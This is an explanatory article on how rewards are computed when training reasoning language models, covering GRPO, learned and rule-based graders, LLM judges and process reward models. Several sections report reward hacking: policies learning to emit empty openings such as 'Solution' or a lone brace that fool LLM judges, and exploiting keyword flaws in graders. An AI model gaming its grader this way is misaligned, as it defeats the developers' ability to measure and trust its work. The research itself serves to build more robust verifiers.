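# Learned reward models in reinforcement learning for reasoning: how answers in mathematics and coding are scored

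## How a reward trains a reasoning model

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since late 2024, developers have used it on a large scale to produce reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working at length before they answer. In his textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models trained successfully in this way.

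In a board game, the rules determine the score. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and knowing only the rules. At the end of each game, it applied the rules to the final position and recorded −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. AlphaZero also used a neural network to estimate mid-game who would win, and it corrected those estimates using the result of every finished game. Because the rules define what counts as a win, the program could get the +1 only by winning.

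The rules of Go define who wins a game, but no such rules exist for scoring a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose or a program meant to do something useful. Someone has to build the score from an answer key, a set of tests, a list of criteria or a second model that judges the work, and any of these can be wrong.

The policy is the model in training. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a problem, consisting of a chain of thought (the reasoning text) and a final answer. A grader gives the rollout a numerical score, the reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this in the field's standard terms: the state is the prompt plus whatever the policy has written so far, and an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). An outcome reward, which scores only the final result, is zero at every token except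 the last. A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, and the single reward at the end has to account for all of them.

### One training step

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) the "workhorse" of current training on checkable problems. DeepSeek introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy attempts the same problem several times, the grader scores each attempt, and training compares the attempts with one another. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's researchers sampled 16 attempts per question and put 32 questions into each step, so each update used 512 attempts. The first model in that work, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million graded attempts. Human markers could not keep up with that, so the grader has to be automatic.

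The comparison produces an advantage for each attempt, a measure of how much better it did than its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Suppose the policy tries a problem four times and only the first attempt is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from it average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875, or about 0.433. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong attempt gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

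Training then changes the model's weights. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the textbook, describes the update as the product of the score and the direction in weight space that would make a given token more likely. A positive score moves the weights in that direction, and a negative score moves them in the opposite direction. GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so training reinforces a mistake in an attempt that happened to end correctly as much as the good steps around it.

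GRPO also limits how far a single update can go. It computes the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio leaves a band around 1, moving it further out doesn't improve the training objective. The band commonly extends 0.2 on either side of 1, so raising a token's probability from 0.01 can improve the objective only up to 0.012.

Because of the division, the scale of the rewards does not affect the advantages. The system in *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scores a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, but the group 1, −1, −1, −1 has exactly the advantages worked out above, as does the group 0.62, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60. This is harmless when a fixed rule assigns the rewards, but when a neural network does, a gap of 0.02 may be noise, and the division gives it as much weight in training as the gap between a right and a wrong answer. Dr. GRPO, a variant of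 the method, leaves the division out.

If all four attempts get the same reward, whether all right or all wrong, every r_i equals the mean and the problem contributes nothing to the update. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick prove that the size of a group's contribution is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, which peaks when half the attempts succeed. If the policy solves a problem with probability p and tries it G times, they give the chance of no contribution as p^G + (1 − p)^G. They applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts at each problem. With groups of 4, 59% of problems would yield no update, compared with 44% for groups of 8 and 17% for groups of 64. The model was always right or always wrong on 11.2% of the problems, so on those success rates no group size would help with them.

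*DAPO* deals with this by discarding such groups and sampling until the batch is full of groups that contain both right and wrong attempts. Added to the system's other changes, this raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. However, *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on problems the policy solves less than half the time, the filter strengthens the push away from wrong attempts more than the push towards right ones. The policy then learns mostly to avoid mistakes it has already made, and less from its rare successes, which are more informative on hard problems.

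### Rewards fitted to comparisons

This arithmetic is the same wherever the rewards come from. A summary or an explanation has no answer to check, so developers commonly ask people which of two responses is better and train a network to predict their choices. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short video clips of an agent's behaviour. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. To build a scalar reward model, they took a language model that could already summarise, added a small output layer that produces a single number, and trained the whole network to predict which summary the human had picked.

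The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the network scores A at 2 and B at 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the human's choice. If the human chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the human chose B, which had a probability of only 27%, the loss is 1.31, and training raises B's score relative to A's. After thousands of pairs, the order of the scores mostly agrees with the human judgments.

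Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). A score of 2 therefore means nothing by itself and does not mean "correct". GRPO can still use such scores because it subtracts the group's mean. The comparisons don't have to come from people. DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs judged by another of its language models.

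A network fitted to comparisons is reliable, at best, on responses like those in its training data, and reinforcement learning tends to move the policy away from them. The usual restraint is the KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Developers keep a frozen copy of the policy as a reference model. Stiennon and colleagues then subtract a charge from the reward:

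R = r − β log(π / π_ref)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the current policy gives to the response, π_ref is the probability that the reference gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference to write a certain response, the penalty lowers that response's reward by about 2.3β. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one way of answering and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, which is the start of over-optimisation.

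It is less clear how much of this restraint reasoning models need. *DeepSeekMath*, which used a trained reward model, set the coefficient β at 0.04. For R1-Zero, which used fixed rules, DeepSeek set it at 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. *DAPO* drops the term, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point. The models and set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison. Still, a fixed rule has no training data for the model's outputs to stray from, so the second of Stiennon and colleagues' purposes for the term does not apply.

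### "Learned" and "verifiable"

A reward is learned if a neural network computes it, while "verifiable" describes a task whose result somebody can check, though discussions of reasoning models often contrast "learned" rewards with "verifiable" ones. According to Lambert, his group first planned to use the term "ground truth" rewards for what became reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They changed it because many tasks have no single true answer to compare with but can still be checked. For example, thousands of different programs may pass the same tests.

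The first GRPO experiments, reported in *DeepSeekMath*, used both a rule and a learned reward model. The problems came from GSM8K and MATH, two collections with known answers. A rule that checked final answers supplied the labels for training the reward model, which then scored responses during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's researchers saw a benefit in the model's scores, which were finer than a right-or-wrong check and let training reinforce some responses more strongly than others.

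Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, combined the two in another order. They first used a verifiable reward to train a language model to judge answers, on tasks where its verdicts could be checked. They then used its judgments as a learned reward for a second model, including on tasks with no checkable answer. The judge is a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before giving a score, whereas a scalar reward model outputs only the number.

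### Three questions about a grader

It is useful to classify graders by whether they run a neural network, whether that network, if there is one, was trained to grade or is a general-purpose model only prompted with instructions, and whether they receive a reference answer.

A grader's design affects how it can fail. A persuasive style does not affect fixed code, but the code can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes rule-based verifiers as large sets of handwritten equivalence rules that struggle with cases such as a change of units. A neural network handles varied wording better but can be manipulated through wording. Its quality depends on the labels used if developers trained it to grade, or on the general model's existing ability to judge answers if they only prompted it. A reference answer makes grading much easier because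 the grader only has to decide whether two expressions match, without solving the problem.

| Grader | Runs a neural network? | Trained to grade? | Receives a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | No | Does not apply | Yes |
| Unit tests | No | Does not apply | In part: expected outputs for chosen inputs |
| Model comparing with a key | Yes | Either trained or only prompted | Yes |
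| Proof grader | Yes | Yes, in the case below | No |
| Rubric judge | Yes | Either trained or only prompted | Not necessarily: it works from a list of criteria |

Lambert gives simple examples of the first two. When asked for the sum of the primes below 20, the policy writes its answer in a marked box, and a line of code checks whether the box contains 77. When asked for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, the policy earns a reward of 1 if the function returns 55 for the tenth number and passes the other tests. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained the proof grader in the table on proofs that mathematicians had marked 0, 0.5 or 1. The grader receives the problem, the proof and written marking guidelines, but no reference solution. Because it uses guidelines, the last two rows of the table overlap.

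### Training rewards and answer selection

A scorer can also help select among a finished model's answers. The model produces several answers to a question, and some procedure picks one without changing the model's weights. A training reward does change the weights, and the grader is no longer needed once training ends. A statement that a system "uses a verifier" could refer to either use. A poor selection procedure makes the user miss a better answer that the model had already found. A flaw in a training reward is more serious because it can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

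Training on rule-based rewards raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. Sampling several answers to each problem and keeping the most common one then raised the score to 86.7% without a grader.

Shao and colleagues used proof scores both to train a model and to search for proofs. During training, their proof grader supplied the reward for the model that writes proofs. The finished model had also learned to grade proofs, and they used it to search for proofs for the hardest competition problems. It wrote 64 candidate proofs and assessed each one 64 times, then revised those with the highest average scores based on the faults it had found. The search repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 assessments.

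## Rewards for mathematics problems with a known answer

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modern systems often score mathematics problems with a known answer by combining answer extraction, exact matching, symbolic simplification and a reward for correct formatting. DeepSeek used a reward of this kind to train R1-Zero.

### From a written solution to a number

Suppose the correct answer is 1/2 and the policy ends its solution with 0.50 in a box. The scoring program extracts the contents of the box, normalises them by removing spaces, stray punctuation and typesetting commands that don't affect the meaning, and tests whether the result equals the correct answer. Comparing characters would wrongly reject 0.50. A numerical test converts both answers to decimals and accepts the policy's answer if they differ by less than a small tolerance. A symbolic test uses algebra software to simplify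 both expressions, so it can also match (x + 1)² with x² + 2x + 1.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the extraction method alone can shift a model's score on the MATH collection by up to 10 points. One audit in the review tested four configurations of popular checkers on the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or larger, which is what a tolerance of one part in 10,000 would produce.

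R1-Zero's reward had two parts with equal weight:

R = R_accuracy + R_format

The first part of the reward checked the final answer. The second encouraged the policy to put its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag. If each part is worth 1, a correct answer with the tags earns 2, a wrong answer with the tags earns 1, and a wrong answer without them earns 0. Early in training, the policy can therefore earn more by learning to use the tags, even when it can't solve the problem. Once every attempt has the tags, the extra point cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, and the attempts' scores differ only by whether the answer is correct.

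Neither part of the reward scores the quality of the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as deliberate, because its researchers suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would limit what the model could discover. As R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, its answers grew longer and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches. The AIME suits this kind of reward because every answer is a whole number. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which the reward did not penalize, and DeepSeek added a language consistency reward when it trained R1.

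DeepSeek's researchers said they did not use a neural reward model on reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model to keep up would have required more computing power and complicated the process.

### Correct answers that rules reject

Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers but rarely accept wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested three of them on solutions to problems from four training collections, using GPT-4o's judgments as the standard after confirming that they agreed closely with human judgments. On solutions by a strong reasoning model, about 99% or more of the answers each checker accepted were correct. The simplest checker, which mostly compares strings, accepted 86% of the correct answers on average. The other two can interpret mathematical notation and accepted 92% and 93%.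 The share of correct answers accepted fell to between 78% and 88% on the hardest collection, and to between 35% and 58% on general science questions.

One of the rejected answers gave an angle as 45° where the key had π/4. In another, the key used the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the model wrote the equivalent formula n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. Aggarwal and colleagues found a checker that failed to match −4ni with −4in, and one that rejected a correct infinite product because it used m instead of n as the index.

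These errors increase as models improve, because stronger models solve more problems whose answers are complicated to write. They also slow learning. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which correcting the false rejections raised the trained model's score from 51.82 to 54.46.

Problems with several valid answers are also hard to score. If an equation has the solutions 2 and 3, the policy may list them in either order. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify, a widely used checker, can misjudge problems with multiple answers. If a problem asks for any number divisible by both 4 and 6, a program whose key contains only 12 will reject 24. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong and found that 16.4% of them were right. They had been rejected because the key was incomplete or the equivalence check failed.

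### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. An answer checker would give this solution full marks, and training would reinforce the method. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether this is a grading error depends on what the designer meant to reward. It is an error if the aim was valid reasoning, but not if the aim was only a correct final answer.

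Multiple-choice questions make such shortcuts easy, since a blind guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice questions in mathematics and engineering, models' scores fell by 10–20%. One model had solved a problem by working backwards from the options, but without them it made false assumptions and got the same problem wrong.

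Aggarwal and colleagues trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on questions about the same subjects in different formats. The model's average score over eight tests was 13.3 before training. Training on multiple-choice questions raised it to about 25, compared with 31 for questions with numerical answers and 32 for those with answers such as equations and matrices. The multiple-choice set was the largest of the three, so a shortage of questions doesn't explain its poor result. They suspect that the training rewarded reasoning from the options.

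### Using a language model to compare answers

A language model can reduce false rejections by judging whether the policy's answer is equivalent to the reference answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* used a model to check only the answers that the rule had rejected, which preserved the rule's reliable acceptances. The checker was a small general-purpose model that had not been trained to grade. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with this hybrid, reached an average score of 57.3 on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 for the rule alone, but training took 25.7% longer. Larger systems have also used learned graders for mathematics. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained with rewards from an outcome reward model and a generative reward model.

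The choice of grader matters most when the answers are complicated. Aggarwal and colleagues built a training set of 248,748 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on this set and on DeepScaleR, an existing collection with mostly numerical answers, using three graders. The scores are averages over the same eight tests, on which the untrained model scored 13.31.

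| Grader | Trained to grade? | Score after numerical answers | Score after mathematical objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, a rule-based checker | Does not apply | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model | Yes | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general-purpose model | No, only prompted | 30.45 | 31.80 |

When the answers were numbers, the three graders gave similar results. When they were mathematical objects, training with the rule, Math-Verify, produced a small gain, while training with the small trained verifier left the policy worse than before. Yet the trained verifier had agreed with human judges on 82.74% of a set of difficult comparisons, against 5.95% for Math-Verify. The researchers had chosen cases on which Math-Verify disagreed with OpenAI's o3, so the 5.95% does not measure its general accuracy.

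The "known" answers in this experiment also came from a model. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the problems and attempted each one eight times, and the researchers kept an answer as the reference if at least five attempts agreed on it. The same model then compared the policy's answers with these references, so any mistake it makes consistently could affect both the references and the grading. In the final tests, however, a different model, o3, judged the mathematical-object answers.

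In a second set of experiments, Aggarwal and colleagues trained the judge on responses from the same policy it would grade. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy learned more from a trained 32-billion-parameter judge than from Math-Verify or a scalar reward model, and the advantage was largest on problems that rules grade poorly. Judges trained this way also did better than the larger GPT-OSS-120B, which was only prompted to grade. The method worked only when the judge was considerably stronger than the policy.

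### How grading errors affect training

Let a be the false-positive rate, the chance that a grader accepts a wrong answer. Let b be the false-negative rate, the chance that it rejects a right one. If rewards are 0 or 1, right answers earn 1 − b on average and wrong answers earn a. The gap between them is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

Gupta and Joshi show why this gap matters in GRPO. Every attempt earns at least a on average. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes this shared amount and leaves a difference of 1 − a − b, instead of 1, for training to learn from. It then rescales that difference by dividing by the standard deviation. If the gap is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

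A grader that accepts 2% of wrong answers (a = 2%) and rejects 10% of right ones (b = 10%) has a gap of 0.88, but most of the answers it rewards can be wrong when the problems are hard. Suppose the policy gets only 1% of its attempts right. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right, and the grader accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 198 of the 9,900 wrong attempts, so about 69% of the 288 rewarded answers are wrong. If the policy got half its attempts right, only about 2% of the rewarded answers would be wrong.

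The gap is still 0.88 in both cases, so a right answer remains far more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one. But on a problem that the policy never solves, correct grading would give all 16 attempts in a group a reward of 0, and they would contribute nothing to the update. With a = 2%, there is a 28% chance that the grader accepts at least one of them. If it accepts exactly one, that attempt gets an advantage of 3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26, so the update reinforces the wrong attempt as strongly as it would a single correct one.

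### Random and systematic errors

This calculation assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be marked correct. When errors are random in this way, training can still work with many of them. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which reduces the gap to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.85% without the reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although the gap was then 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

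A systematic error depends on some feature of the response, such as its format or a particular word, and a policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature. It can avoid some false rejections by writing its answers in the form the checker expects, but it can also learn to trigger false acceptances. Egashira and colleagues built graders with known flaws for simple arithmetic tasks. When the grader accepted any response containing the word "python", the trained policy solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When the grader accepted responses beginning with "Certainly", the policy stopped improving at 64.3%. The policy did not learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time, because the flaw offered too little advantage.

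A grader with a low average error rate can still be exploited if its errors follow a pattern. If it accepts 2% of wrong answers at random, the policy can't increase its reward by changing how it writes them, but if the accepted answers all share a phrase, the policy may learn to use that phrase every time.

### Responses that fool model verifiers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered such a flaw when one of their training runs collapsed. They had prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, to judge each response by comparing it with the reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted only of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct.

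They then tested ten such empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. The results give little reason to expect that size alone solves the problem, though these models are now old. Among the Qwen models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined good judgment with fairly low error rates, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts sometimes increased errors. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it raised Qwen2.5-72B's error rate from 87.6% to 95.5%.

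To fix the flaw, Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then trained two verifiers on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples. The smaller verifier accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. On normal answers, it agreed with human graders as often as GPT-4o did. None of the ten test responses appeared among the fragments, so the verifier had learned to reject more than the specific phrases it was trained on.

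A simpler measure is to remove the question from the judge's prompt, so that the judge only compares the two answers. This cut Qwen2.5-72B's error rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero and on MATH from 78.7% to 2.8%. Leaving out the question may also explain why *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports much lower rates for the same model on similar tricks, mostly around 1% or less. Its prompt for judges without special training omitted the question and included an instruction to reject nonsense. Some questions outside mathematics can't be graded this way, because the judge needs the question to make sense of the answers.

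Neither measure shows that a verifier is safe against tricks nobody has tried. Gupta and Joshi describe later work that searched judges' own likely outputs for deceptive tokens. Some of these tokens pushed error rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and test set. Gupta and Joshi treat this as an upper bound, because a policy may never find those tokens in training.

Training a verifier for accuracy can make it easier to fool. *From Accuracy to Robustness* describes a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that recognised more correct answers after training than before. When it served as the second-stage judge, the reward rose sharply after about 450 training iterations, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long gibberish. The reward from another verifier, which gives its verdict without writing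 out its reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. The paper suggests that deceptive answers have more opportunity to mislead a verifier that writes out its reasoning.

### Keeping a reward model within limits

A scalar reward model can score answers that a rule can't parse, and it can rank attempts that the rule treats as equal. But it also accepts far more wrong answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared several graders on 750 solutions to problems with hard-to-check answers. The best rule accepted 68.4% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model trained for mathematics, accepted 91.7% of the right answers at its most lenient setting, but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

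Their method, HERO, lets the rule decide which of two ranges an attempt's reward falls in and uses the reward model to place it within that range. It first separates the attempts that the rule accepted from those it rejected. Within each set, it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If s is the rescaled score, the reward is

−α + 2αs for a rejected attempt

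(1 − β) + 2βs for an accepted attempt

With α and β both set to 0.1, answers that the rule rejects receive a reward between −0.1 and 0.1, and answers it accepts receive between 0.9 and 1.1. A rejected answer therefore always receives less than an accepted one, whatever score the reward model gives it. On tests with hard-to-check answers, a model trained from Qwen3-4B-Base with HERO scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 when trained with the rule alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone.

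The rule offers no such protection when it rejects every attempt in a group. The reward model then decides the ranking alone, and the division in standard GRPO removes the effect of the narrow range. This is useful if the top-scoring attempt was a right answer that the rule failed to recognise, but if the reward model was wrong, training reinforces its error at full strength. Tao and colleagues also multiply each problem's rewards by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is higher for problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. This weight can only have an effect if the training method omits the division, which would otherwise cancel it.

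### Rewards from the likelihood of the reference answer

Another approach uses the answer key without checking the policy's answer. The policy writes its reasoning, and the training program then calculates the probability the policy gives to the reference answer after that reasoning. Gupta and Joshi list this probability among the rewards that need no checker. If the reference answer has three tokens and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the reward is their product, about 0.65. If the reasoning led to a different answer, the probabilities might be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, for a reward of 0.05.

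The probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer is a learned reward, although the network was not trained to grade. Using it avoids the need to write equivalence rules, but the form of the answer still matters. A policy that has correctly reached 0.5 may assign a low probability to the characters "1/2". Long reference answers also tend to get lower rewards, because the reward is a product of token probabilities and each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1.

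### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. This is surprising because a grader that tosses a coin accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often, so the policy should learn nothing about mathematics from it. The first version of the paper also reported gains of 13.8 points from rewarding format alone and 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers.

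Their explanation involves GRPO's limit on how much an update can change a token's probability, commonly 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by only 11% before it reaches 1, so the upper limit never affects it, while the lower limit still restrains decreases. Over many random updates, behaviour that was already common therefore becomes more common. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, often reasoned by writing computer code without running it, and the share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90% under these uninformative rewards. The same rewards often produced no gain in two other model families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

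Later researchers disagreed about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning Qwen had already seen the test problems during its earlier training. On newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily only with correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this with an analysis of the model's internal layers that links the gains to the recall of memorised test items. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), whose researchers believed their training data was free of contamination, argues instead that random rewards combined with the update limit mainly change how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible answers. The two explanations are compatible, because an update that favours likely outputs would also favour memorised answers.

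*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model, but on only two of the tasks tested. A large gain in a Qwen model is weak evidence that a reward measures correctness unless the researchers also try a random reward or a second family of models. The verifier experiments in *From Accuracy to Robustness* used a Qwen policy, as did some of those by Tao and colleagues, but both studies compared different graders on the same policy, so a gain that any reward would have produced can't by itself explain the differences they found.

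## Rewards for individual reasoning steps

Suppose a policy writes a twelve-step solution whose only mistake is in step nine. The answer checker gives it 0, and if other attempts in the group succeeded, GRPO lowers the probability of all twelve steps, including the eight correct ones before the mistake. Over many attempts, the probability of the good steps recovers because they appear more often in successful solutions than in failed ones, but hard problems provide few successes to learn from. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that most solutions to such problems contain an error somewhere, so one more "wrong" label adds little information. The difficulty of telling which steps caused a result is called the credit assignment problem.

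A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, usually each line or paragraph. Pan and colleagues define the reward as zero at every token except the last one of each step, so a ten-step solution receives ten rewards instead of one.

### Human labels for steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. One model learned only from whether its final answers were right, while another learned to imitate full solutions written by people. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% and 22.3%. But when the final answer was correct, human raters found a faulty step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions, compared with 11.4% for the model that imitated people. In one case, the outcome-trained model correctly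 calculated that a man uses 6 face masks a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", and still reached the right total of 12.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a PRM. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which produced 9,856 step labels. During reinforcement learning, the policy generated 96 candidates for each step, the PRM selected the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the policy on the completed solutions. The resulting system got 12.9% of final answers wrong, and 3.8% of its solutions with correct answers contained a faulty step. A system trained with an outcome reward model, which predicts whether the final answer will be right, did just as well, at 12.7% and 3.4%.

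The outcome model had apparently learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step was easier for the network than computing the answer. They expected feedback on steps and feedback on outcomes to diverge more outside mathematics, where a bad step doesn't necessarily spoil the result.

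In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more labels, on harder problems from the MATH dataset. Annotators marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project they stopped at the first mistake. The researchers mainly showed them wrong solutions that the current process reward model (PRM) rated highly, because these exposed its errors. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The trained PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Four steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.81, but if one falls to 0.2, the score drops to 0.17.

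Lightman and colleagues used a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 to generate 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The solution that their process reward model scored highest was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model's choice and 69.6% for the most common answer. They had trained the outcome model on a different and much larger set of solutions, so they also ran a smaller experiment in which they trained both kinds of model on the same solutions. In that experiment, the process reward model's choices were correct more often at every dataset size.

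These experiments tested the step scores only for selecting among finished answers. The model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed, and the researchers left training it on the step scores with reinforcement learning to later work.

### Labels from repeated continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a language model called the completer. It takes a solution up to a given step and finishes it N times, and a program checks the finished answers against the key. Each step can then receive one of two labels:

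soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

Suppose a coat costs $80, and a shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% tax, so the final price is $66. A policy's solution has three steps:

| Step | Right answers in 8 continuations | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discount is $20. | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
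| The reduced price is 80 − 20 = 50. | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Adding $5 tax gives $55. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The subtraction in the second step is wrong, but two of the completer's continuations corrected it. The hard label therefore marks the step as good and places the first error one step too late.

A valid step can also wrongly receive a hard label of 0. If the remaining problem is so hard that the completer solves it only 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight continuations fail. Both labels measure the completer's chance of success from that point, which depends on the completer's ability as well as on the step.

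Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With a strong completer and four continuations, 86% of the hard labels were correct. More continuations lowered the accuracy because they gave the completer more chances to recover from a bad step.

Unlike Lightman and colleagues, Wang and colleagues used their process reward model (PRM) for reinforcement learning. Training with it raised Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% for training with an outcome reward model. On MATH, the score rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% with the outcome reward model. Both rewards were learned, so the comparison doesn't show that step scores beat a direct check of the answer. Before training, the PRM's choice among 256 solutions to a MATH problem was right more often than the most common answer, but after training it was right less often than the most common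 answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy.

### Finding errors and choosing answers

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, trained a PRM on labels derived from continuations and found the results disappointing. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* compares it with PRMs trained on labels from a prompted language model and from human annotators. The researchers tested how well each PRM chose among eight answers and, on the ProcessBench test, how well it found the first wrong step in a solution. The ProcessBench score, F1, combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones.

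| Source of step labels | Training examples | Right answers chosen (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
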